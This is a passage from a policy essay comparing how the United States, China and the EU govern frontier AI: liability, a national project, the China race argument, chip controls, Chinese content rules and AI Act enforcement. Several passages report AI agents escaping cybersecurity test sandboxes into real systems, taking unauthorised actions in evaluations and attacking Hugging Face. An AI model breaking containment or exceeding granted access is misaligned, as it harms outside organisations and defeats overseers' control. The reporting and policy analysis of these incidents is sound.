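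Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants Congress to go further and proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, independent evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build its successors, and a rule that capability may not pass certain thresholds until safety catches up. A regulator could block the release of a model that proved too dangerous. He also opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that critics find this too weak, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), which improves the chances of some federal law, though Trump could veto it.

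### What competition corrects and what it leaves out

Defenders of the American arrangement argue that competition produces new ideas and eliminates bad ones. Jamison (2025), in *AI needs an innovative free market to grow*, credits the free market for the 40 major AI models that American companies released in 2024, compared with 15 from China and three from Europe. The count is weak evidence for that explanation. Stanford's figures for 2023 list 21 models from the European Union, and if the two counts are comparable, Europe's institutions cannot explain the drop to three, because they hardly changed in one year.

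The claim that competition corrects errors matters more for safety. Amodei says this can happen through hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. Competition also spread a promise about outside evaluators. Anthropic promised in September to give them the same access as employees, and OpenAI then made the same promise. But Mowshowitz writes that the laboratories have not given the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. Competition therefore also gave both companies a reason to limit evaluators' access.

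Rival laboratories can learn from each other's mistakes only if they make different ones. In the summer of 2026, agents from both leading laboratories got out of cybersecurity tests and into real systems. Britain's AI Security Institute then reported unauthorised actions by both companies' latest models in a routine evaluation. A customer who switched from one company to the other because of these incidents would have found the same problem there.

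The main argument against leaving the pace to companies is that they do not bear the full cost of a disaster. Suppose that releasing a model three months early would earn a company $10 billion, with a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs the world $5 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the company should wait unless the public gains a great deal from having the model sooner. But a company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, even if the courts make it pay everything it has. Its own expected loss is only $5 billion, so releasing early looks profitable. These numbers are invented, but a company's expected loss is smaller than the world's whenever the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth.

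Liability law therefore works better for small accidents than for very large ones. Amodei agrees that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Karpf (2026) goes further in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that a race between a few companies for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes. He notes that Amodei was warning about commercial incentives while preparing to sell shares in the company that was winning the race.

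OpenAI also asks for common rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, write that they increasingly make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. They suggest setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. A company that passed a threshold would have to show that people could still monitor its models. Such rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. They might also protect the companies that helped to write them, and Ferguson has warned against using safety to build a "moat" against competitors.

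### One national project

Some people want to replace the competing laboratories with a single government project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI. The main arguments for a single project are security and time.

A model's parameters fit on a few storage devices, and a spy who copied them would wipe out years of advantage. A government project could vet its staff as strictly as a weapons laboratory does and keep its computers off the internet. The 18,000 vulnerabilities at Anthropic and OpenAI's repeated escapes give little reassurance about security at private laboratories. However, a single project would also give attackers a single target, and a government can impose security standards on private companies without owning them, as it does with defence contractors. Anthropic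 has already begun training its sensitive models on isolated clusters.

An American laboratory's nearest rival is usually another American one, so a merger could allow more time for safety work. Suppose the second-best American laboratory is two months behind the best, and the best Chinese laboratory is eight months behind. The leader cannot spend three extra months on safety without losing first place at home. A merged American project could spend three months, or even six, and still be ahead of China. It would also have more compute than any of its parts. This is a good argument for coordination, but a law that made all American laboratories wait would provide the same time without a merger, so the case for a single project is stronger on security than on time.

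The strongest objection to a single national project is that it would concentrate power. Whoever directed it would control the country's only frontier models, and if those models were far more capable than anyone else's, Congress and the courts might find it hard to check that person or group. At present an engineer who thinks a laboratory is reckless can leave for another, and customers can switch. The government can also investigate private laboratories, and would be less willing to investigate its own. Altman and Brockman write, correctly, that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

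A single project could also lose the benefit of independent attempts, as the Fifth Generation project did. An AI project could avoid this by pursuing several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did when nobody knew which method of producing bomb material would work. Private investors fairly often keep funding an approach their own leadership dislikes, but it is less clear that officials would. Critics also expect a state project to provoke China.

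### The "race with China" argument

American companies have used competition with China to oppose regulation since at least 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument through later policy debates. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047, which would have required safety tests before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta used the same warning against state laws. OpenAI's submission to the government that year mentioned China more than 30 times, using it to support requests ranging from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules.

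It is harder to show that the lobbyists' arguments changed the result. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his stated reason was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure but not testing. The effect on federal policy is easier to see. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day China's DeepSeek released its R1 model. His adviser David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies without regard for whether China would do the same. The administration's 2025 AI plan announced a race for "global dominance" in its first line and discouraged state regulation.

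Companies also use the same argument to support opposite policies. Anthropic uses it to ask for stricter export controls on chips, while the chip maker Nvidia uses it to oppose them, saying that America wins if the world runs on American hardware. The argument therefore gives little reason to prefer either policy. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while seeking billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI. One official concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. Transformer also has an indirect interest, because its main funder has close links with Anthropic, as the article discloses.

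The argument can be partly right even though companies profit from it. Amodei, who has done more than any other executive to promote a slowdown, rejects a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks the United States has a large enough lead, and enough ways to hold China back, to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. How much caution the lead allows depends on whether China is trying to build the same kind of AI, and Transformer points out that AI+, the most comprehensive statement of Beijing's AI strategy, never mentions AGI.

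## China: state direction and competing firms

China's government publishes national plans for AI, its funds and state-owned companies invest in leading laboratories, and its regulators can stop a product at short notice. But private firms build most of the country's best models, and they choose their own methods and compete hard with one another. DeepSeek, the best known of them, had no outside investors until 2026. China's AI development is therefore only partly state-led, and the state leads more in chips and surveillance than in frontier models.

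### Who does what

The central government sets broad aims. Its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council (China's cabinet) set out in detail in August 2025, is mostly about the use of AI, with targets of over 70 percent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that both programmes are geared towards bringing AI into fields like manufacturing, health care, education and government services (Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Officials can measure progress against the adoption targets, but the targets don't specify what kind of model laboratories should train, whereas Japan's MITI had picked the technical approach itself.

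Ministries do set more specific tasks. In July 2026, seven ministries, including the industry ministry, opened competition for 24 projects in fields such as AI, humanoid robots and computing power. They will give more weight to applicants' technical ability and commercial prospects than to company size or number of patents, according to 민 (2026), in *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다*.

Local governments do much of the spending. According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, about 80 percent of the competition for state support takes place at the local level, and the support often goes to whole sectors rather than chosen firms. If a dozen cities each back a local company, the country gets a dozen competitors. This preserves the parallel experiments that Frey fears central control destroys, but it lowers profits. Total profits in electric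 vehicles fell by 33 percent between 2017 and 2024. Support is also unpredictable, which makes private investors wary. About a third of industries receive it for only one year, and about a quarter for more than ten.

The laboratories decide what to build, and they compete in ways that a ministry trying to protect national champions would be unlikely to arrange. Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, presented its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Within days the internet company Alibaba, a Moonshot shareholder, responded with Qwen3.8, a model of similar size. DeepSeek competes on price. It made a 75 percent discount on its V4 Pro model permanent, which left the model about 35 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 per unit of text produced, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

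### The state as a shareholder

State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to a Chinese data provider cited in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). The money passes through national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned companies and privately managed funds. It comes with general instructions, such as President Xi Jinping's call on 8 July 2026 for investors to start early, be patient and favour "hard technology". Robotics is a main target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

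The 90 percent figure overstates the state's role in frontier AI, because much of the funding doesn't pass through private-equity funds. Alibaba funds its own models. When DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in mid-2026, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed about 20 billion yuan.

A state-backed AI investment fund bought into DeepSeek directly in that round and kept its voting rights, while the other outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year lock-up, according to The Decoder, citing the American technology publication The Information. Other parts of the deal are confirmed by official documents. The luggage maker Anhui Korrun told its stock exchange that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265 percent, which values DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan,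 according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026).

More state money followed in the autumn, when some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions took part in DeepSeek's second funding round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) cites company registration records that list two of the state-owned investors, China Mobile and China Telecom, alongside private ones such as Tencent and the battery maker CATL. The round's investment vehicle holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, and China Mobile contributed about 7.7 percent of the vehicle's money, which gives China Mobile only about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek.

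The evidence on Moonshot is weaker. Exame's *Moonshot AI atinge avaliação de US$ 35 bilhões após nova rodada* (2026) names the national AI fund among the leaders of a $3.5 billion round in July 2026. A subheading in the Korean report by 민 says only that the fund appears to have joined. Both rely on Bloomberg, but the Bloomberg story that The Straits Times ran as *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) doesn't mention the fund. The fund probably did invest, but no public record confirms this yet.

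Other state money in Moonshot is easier to trace. A fund linked to the national social security fund appeared among its registered shareholders in early July (Bianews' *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026)). China Mobile joined its May round, led by the venture arm of the delivery company Meituan (iAfrica's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation* (2026)). The national AI fund has also agreed to invest in Kling, Kuaishou's AI video business, in a deal reported at 1.4 billion yuan (TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026)).

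These investments came after the laboratories had succeeded. DeepSeek built the V3 and R1 models that made it famous before it had taken any outside money, so state shareholding can't explain them. The state hasn't bought control either. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang's own investment was large enough to keep the company in his hands. The fund probably gained a say in DeepSeek's decisions and a better view of its plans. The state hardly needs shares to stop a company. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology firm, two days before trading was due to begin.

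### Police cameras and commercial software

The best statistical evidence that the Chinese state has helped AI firms concerns data. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then premier, said that government agencies controlled 80 percent of the country's data. A firm that sells facial recognition to a police department works with the department's video, and it may be able to use what it learns in a product for shops. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether this happens.

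They describe a firm's output of commercial software with a production function:

*q = F(g, p, s, n)*

Here *g* is government data, *p* is private data, *s* is inputs that serve government and commercial work equally well, such as tools for managing large datasets, and *n* is inputs that can serve only one at a time, such as an engineer's time. A police contract raises *g* and perhaps *s*, but it takes engineers away from commercial products, which lowers *n*, so the total effect could be positive or negative.

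Beraja and his co-authors identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and matched them to a database of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of the firms, 1,095 had won at least one contract. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. To measure output, the researchers counted the new software and major upgrades that the firms had registered with the government, and used a neural network to classify these products as commercial, government or general.

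Comparing firms that won contracts with firms that did not would prove little, because better firms win more contracts, and a contract also brings money and connections. So the researchers compared two kinds of police contract. They called a contract data-rich if the local area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. The estimate is then a difference between two changes:

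*effect of data = (rise in releases after a data-rich contract) − (rise in releases after a data-scarce contract)*

Both kinds of contract bring money and police connections, so the effects of these should largely cancel out in the comparison. Firms with contracts in data-rich areas produced about two additional commercial products each over three years. They also produced more government software, so the police work did not crowd out the commercial work. The two groups of firms had not been diverging before the contracts, which makes it less likely that the data-rich areas had just picked faster-growing companies.

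When Beraja and colleagues checked the neural network that sorted products by customer, it was right only 72 percent of the time. If it labelled some police software as commercial, the estimate would be too high, because data-rich contracts also led to more police software. They reduced this risk by counting a product as commercial only when its description was clearly about a commercial use.

A companion paper, *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local unrest leads Chinese authorities to buy more facial recognition technology, and that these purchases help to suppress later unrest. The state was eager to buy the technology because it helped the state stay in power, and innovation was partly a by-product of this demand.

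These results don't carry over easily to frontier models. The scarce input for facial recognition was video of faces, and the police had the most. Language models learn mostly from text, much of which is on the public internet, and Chinese laboratories are short of chips above all. The increase of two registered products also measures how much a firm sells, not whether its products were better than those available abroad. The study compares one group of state contractors with another, so it cannot show what the industry would have looked like without the state. The parallel is closer for AI that works in the physical world. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to record training data, which private firms would find expensive to collect.

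*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), a later paper by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman with Wenwei Peng, found that government funds spread their investments across more of the country than private funds and chose firms that looked weaker at the time. Yet those firms went on to grow faster than the ones private funds had picked, and private funds tended to follow the government's money. This may be because local officials know things about nearby firms that investors in Shanghai don't. But a small firm can also grow quickly because it started small, and private investors may follow the state because its backing makes permits and contracts easier to get. The investments were not assigned at random, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of police contracts. It is also of little use for understanding DeepSeek, which did not look weak when the state fund became involved.

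### Working around the chip controls

American export controls affect Chinese laboratories more than anything in the AI Plus initiative does. During Donald Trump's first term, the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips, and kept the Dutch firm ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. In October 2022 and again in 2023, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. Chinese laboratories therefore have less compute than American ones. They also have less money, and Chan says both partly explain how Chinese firms work.

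One response is to use each chip more efficiently. Most leading Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, so a very large model needs about as much computation to run as a much smaller one. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also developed versions of attention, the step that relates each word to those before it, that need less computation. Attention otherwise requires a lot of computation for long documents.

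Another method is quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A model of that size takes up 5.6 terabytes of memory at the common 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version fits on a quarter as many chips. Very low precision reduces quality somewhat. American laboratories use all these techniques too, but they need them less.

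Chinese firms also train their models on the outputs of competitors' models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large distillation campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide who was sending the queries. Anthropic attributed the campaigns it found to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. Chan thinks that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that published research from these laboratories shows real innovation. He is probably right, since a laboratory needs a good model of its own before it can use a better model's answers. Still, a Chinese model that depends on distillation is to that extent a product of American AI development.

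Some laboratories probably use American chips despite the export controls, by smuggling them or renting computers abroad. According to The Straits Times, a White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips and repeated allegations of distillation, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If Moonshot did use restricted chips, K3 shows that laboratories can evade the controls. If it used only chips it was allowed to have, K3 shows that a laboratory can come close to the frontier despite the controls. Commentators drew the second conclusion before anyone had established which chips Moonshot used.

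Making chips at home is the slowest response, and the one the state leads most clearly. Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project. Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers with government support, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls. In 2025 domestic chips made up nearly 41 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips, and about half of them came from Huawei. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90 percent of that market. The shift overstates China's progress, because Washington removed much of the competition and buyers who can't get Nvidia's best chips settle for Huawei's.

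Chip production is the main bottleneck. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to make fine circuits by exposing each layer several times on older equipment, which leaves more of the chips faulty. Chinese chipmakers hope to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on) a year within a year or two. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. Each is well behind Nvidia's best, so Huawei links hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity, but China has plenty of it. DeepSeek's V4 runs on Huawei chips, though running a finished model is much easier than training one.

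Chan concludes that the controls slow China's AI in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the longer term. The near-term slowdown is well supported. The effect on the chip industry is harder to judge, because China had been trying to build one for decades and had set ambitious goals for it in 2014, well before the main controls. Some of the present effort would therefore have happened anyway. But Chinese laboratories had little reason to work with Chinese chip makers while they could buy Nvidia's chips, and the controls gave them one.

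### AGI or factories

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, argue in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. They write that most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close, and that its leaders have never made AGI a national priority. The leadership wants AI to help move the economy away from its reliance on cheap exports. Chan agrees that policymakers are not aiming at AGI, and CSIS describes China as betting that models fitted to particular industries will bring returns sooner than frontier models.

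The best evidence for this view is the contrast with chips, where Beijing wanted progress enough to mobilise a whole industry behind a national goal. It has not merged the AI laboratories or pooled their chips for one very large training run, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large investment in such a project.

Some of the firms, however, do want AGI. Liang told investors that he puts AGI research ahead of short-term profit, and the national AI fund bought its shares in DeepSeek anyway. People at Alibaba also talk about achieving AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and a month later the Beijing city government published measures to promote it. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as today's chatbots, and readers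 on each side tend to choose the meaning that supports their view.

China's low spending on AI is weak evidence of whether its government believes in AGI. America's four largest cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. A government that didn't believe in AGI would spend little on giant data centres, but so would one that believed in it and couldn't buy the chips. If the supply of Chinese chips grows as planned and Beijing still spreads them across factories and hospitals, that will be much better evidence about its aims.

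The dispute over the government's aims matters less for safety than the amount written about it suggests. If DeepSeek's engineers build AGI because their founder wanted it, the system will be as dangerous as if the State Council had ordered it. The government's aims matter more for pace, since it could give the laboratories much more compute if it decided to prioritize AGI. They also matter for diplomacy, because a government that wants AI mainly for its factories has less to lose from slowing frontier development.

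It is also unclear whether the emphasis on use has put China ahead in using AI. CSIS compares three surveys with different results. In one from July 2024, 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones. In a McKinsey survey from March 2025, Greater China and North America were almost level, at 56 and 57 percent. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15 percent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26 percent in the United States. The surveys count different things, and the first two cover organisations while the third covers individuals. China clearly leads in factory robots, with more than two million in operation in 2024, over five times the American number. Ding's argument about the spread of technology implies that this lead could come to matter more than a few months' lead in frontier AI, but many of the robots do repetitive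 work that needs no advanced AI.

### What the rules cover

China regulates AI products more strictly than the United States does, but its binding rules mostly cover content and consumers. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require any company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024.

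A 2024 technical standard sets out the assessment. The company has to test its model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others include discrimination and violations of privacy. The company must also keep a list of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is tested on. To guard against excessive caution, there is a second list of questions the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it is tested on. The standard also includes advice to watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps with biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these risks.

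| Instrument | Date | Main concern | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Political and illegal content, privacy, discrimination | Binding |
| Rules on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Emotional dependence, children, users in distress | Binding |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, revised September 2025 | Most kinds of risk, including loss of human control | Guidance |
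| AI Safety Commitments, signed by 17 companies | December 2024 | Safety teams, testing and openness about risks | Voluntary |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | July 2025 | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception, self-replication | Voluntary |

The rules on human-like AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to services such as virtual companions. The December 2025 draft required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable custom human-like agents before the rules began, so the companies evidently expected enforcement. They had reason to, since in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the regulator said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including unregistered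 services and apps that made fake nude pictures.

The documents on catastrophic risk are newer and carry no penalties. A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, and the 2025 revision discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons at some length. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others signed the 2024 commitments. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. It resembles OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. But the laboratory does not control DeepSeek or Moonshot, and neither company has to follow its framework.

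Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see meaningful progress in such steps and point to the network of institutions launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. They note that China still lacked a broad AI law, which the State Council had been working on since mid-2023. Their argument that Beijing takes the risks seriously is plausible, but they mostly cite declarations and new bodies. Chan mentions that American government testers and others have found Chinese models easier to jailbreak.

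Registration could help reduce catastrophic risk because it already lets the state refuse permission, a power American regulators lack. The regulator could expand the 2,000 questions to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, without needing a new law. This would cover only part of the danger, because the Interim Measures exempt research and any service not offered to the public in mainland China. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a Chinese laboratory would not have had to register to run the same test.

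Requiring firms to get permission before they launch a chatbot also gives regulators little control over open-weight models. Moonshot put K3's weights on Hugging Face in late July 2026, and neither Moonshot nor any regulator can withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

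## The European Union: law ahead of frontier laboratories

The European Union regulates frontier models but builds hardly any. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so the strictest duties fall mainly on American and Chinese developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine them in August 2026. By December it had sent dozens of requests for information but imposed no fines.

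### How a model comes under the Act

The Act's rules for models cover general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Under the Commission's guidelines, this includes any model that can generate language and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes a model poses if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

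A developer can estimate this figure before training begins:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Tokens are the word fragments that a model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. Half as much data would put it under. For a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3, the calculation includes only the parameters used for each token.

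The European Commission says developers must notify it when they know they are building a model above the compute threshold for systemic risk. Developers can argue that their model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as one that does. It may need that power for distilled models, which take less compute to train.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, tell the companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, which the news site Arab48 lists from the Commission's guidance. They must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. These duties also apply to models released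 under an open licence. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks. The Act does not set a standard that a model must meet in tests for any of these risks.

To make the duties more concrete, independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can show that they comply by signing it or in another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

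### The first months of enforcement

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *eu ai act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent would be nearly $2 billion at its mid-2026 revenue, almost 2,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

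The office is small for this job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office still used its powers within the month. In late August it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then and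 now expects companies to have their documents ready.

The summer's escapes are a harder case. In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to list every time a model had breached containment, say whether this had affected the EU and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A panel of 60 independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, contributed questions. The Commission had both companies' replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

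The Act may not cover a model's escape from a test, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model got out and affected the EU market. On this reading, the office could punish a company for a badly built sandbox after a model escaped, but could not inspect the sandbox beforehand. Article 55 may give the Commission a better argument that the Act applies, since it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess the risks of developing them. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to do that.

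### Whether foreign models become safer

Supporters of the Act hope that it will also protect people outside Europe. Multinational firms often follow EU rules everywhere because keeping separate versions of a product is expensive. This tendency is called the Brussels effect. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) expect the effect to be particularly relevant to AI models, and say that the number of leading companies that signed the code shows it is already occurring.

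The mechanism is more plausible for safety than for privacy. Once a laboratory has tested whether a model can help with biological weapons, it doesn't need to repeat the test for each country, and better protection against theft of the model's parameters benefits everyone. Companies can more easily limit their compliance with data rules to one region. When Meta came under pressure from Ireland's data protection regulator in June 2024, it paused AI training only in the EU.

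A company that signs a code has only promised to follow it. The Commission says its AI Office has held technical discussions with providers to improve how they assess and reduce risks, but it is describing its own work and doesn't say what any company changed afterwards. There seems to be no independent study comparing developers' safety practices before and after August 2025.

The events of 2026 suggest the effect has been weak so far. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' computers after both companies had signed the code and the duties had applied for most of a year. OpenAI began containing its agents before the Commission could fine anyone, and it had an obvious reason to do so without any law. The prospect of fines may have made later measures more thorough, and there might have been more incidents without the Act. Outsiders could judge the effect much better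 if the Commission published the companies' answers about what they changed and why.

An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), points out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, a weakness that would limit the law's effect anywhere. The signatories want the EU to be able to check these claims, including how much compute a company used and how its models performed in evaluations.

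### Why Europe has so few frontier laboratories

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, came too late to be the main cause of Europe's weakness in AI, although people who credit free markets for America's lead often blame regulation. European companies' share of the European cloud market had already fallen from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, according to Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US*. In 2022 only about 8 percent of the world's top AI researchers worked in continental Europe, by a count that Negele and colleagues cite. Investors could have anticipated the Act after the Commission proposed it in 2021, but European cloud companies had been losing market share for years by then.

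Lack of capital is a better explanation. EU start-ups received about 6 percent of the more than $35 billion invested in AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024. Pension funds can wait years for a return, but EU pension assets were only about 32 percent of GDP in 2022, compared with 142 percent in the United States. Almost a third of the EU's unicorns (private start-ups worth over $1 billion) moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States, where they could raise more. With enough money, a laboratory can rent compute abroad and hire back researchers who left. But investors also put money where the best laboratories already are, so Europe's lack of capital is also partly a result of its weakness in AI.

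Energy matters more for where companies put data centres than for who trains the best models. In the EU, industrial electricity cost more than two and a half times as much as in the United States in 2023, and approval for a new data centre takes about four years on average. In a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputers, the EU hosts nearly 5 percent of total performance and the United States about 75 percent. A European company can still train its models on American computers if it can pay for them and the US government allows it.

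The single market is also only partly unified. Electricity grids are still largely national, pension savings are concentrated in a few countries, and AI researchers are spread across many small centres. An engineer who leaves a European laboratory may have to change countries to join a competitor, while one in San Francisco can do so without leaving the city.

Regulation in a broader sense does explain part of the gap. It includes slow permits, which have little to do with AI safety, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since 2018 has kept companies from freely training AI on data they collected for another service. But Britain kept almost the same data law after leaving the EU, and about as many top researchers worked there in 2022 as in all of continental Europe. This suggests that data law isn't decisive, although Britain's strength in AI began before the GDPR.

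The AI Act may widen the gap in future. Foreign companies that sell in Europe have the same duties, but a fixed compliance cost is harder on a smaller company. A hypothetical cost of $3 million a year would be 5 percent of the $60 million in revenue that analysts projected for Mistral in 2025, but only 0.03 percent of OpenAI's $10 billion.

### Mistral and the public computing programmes

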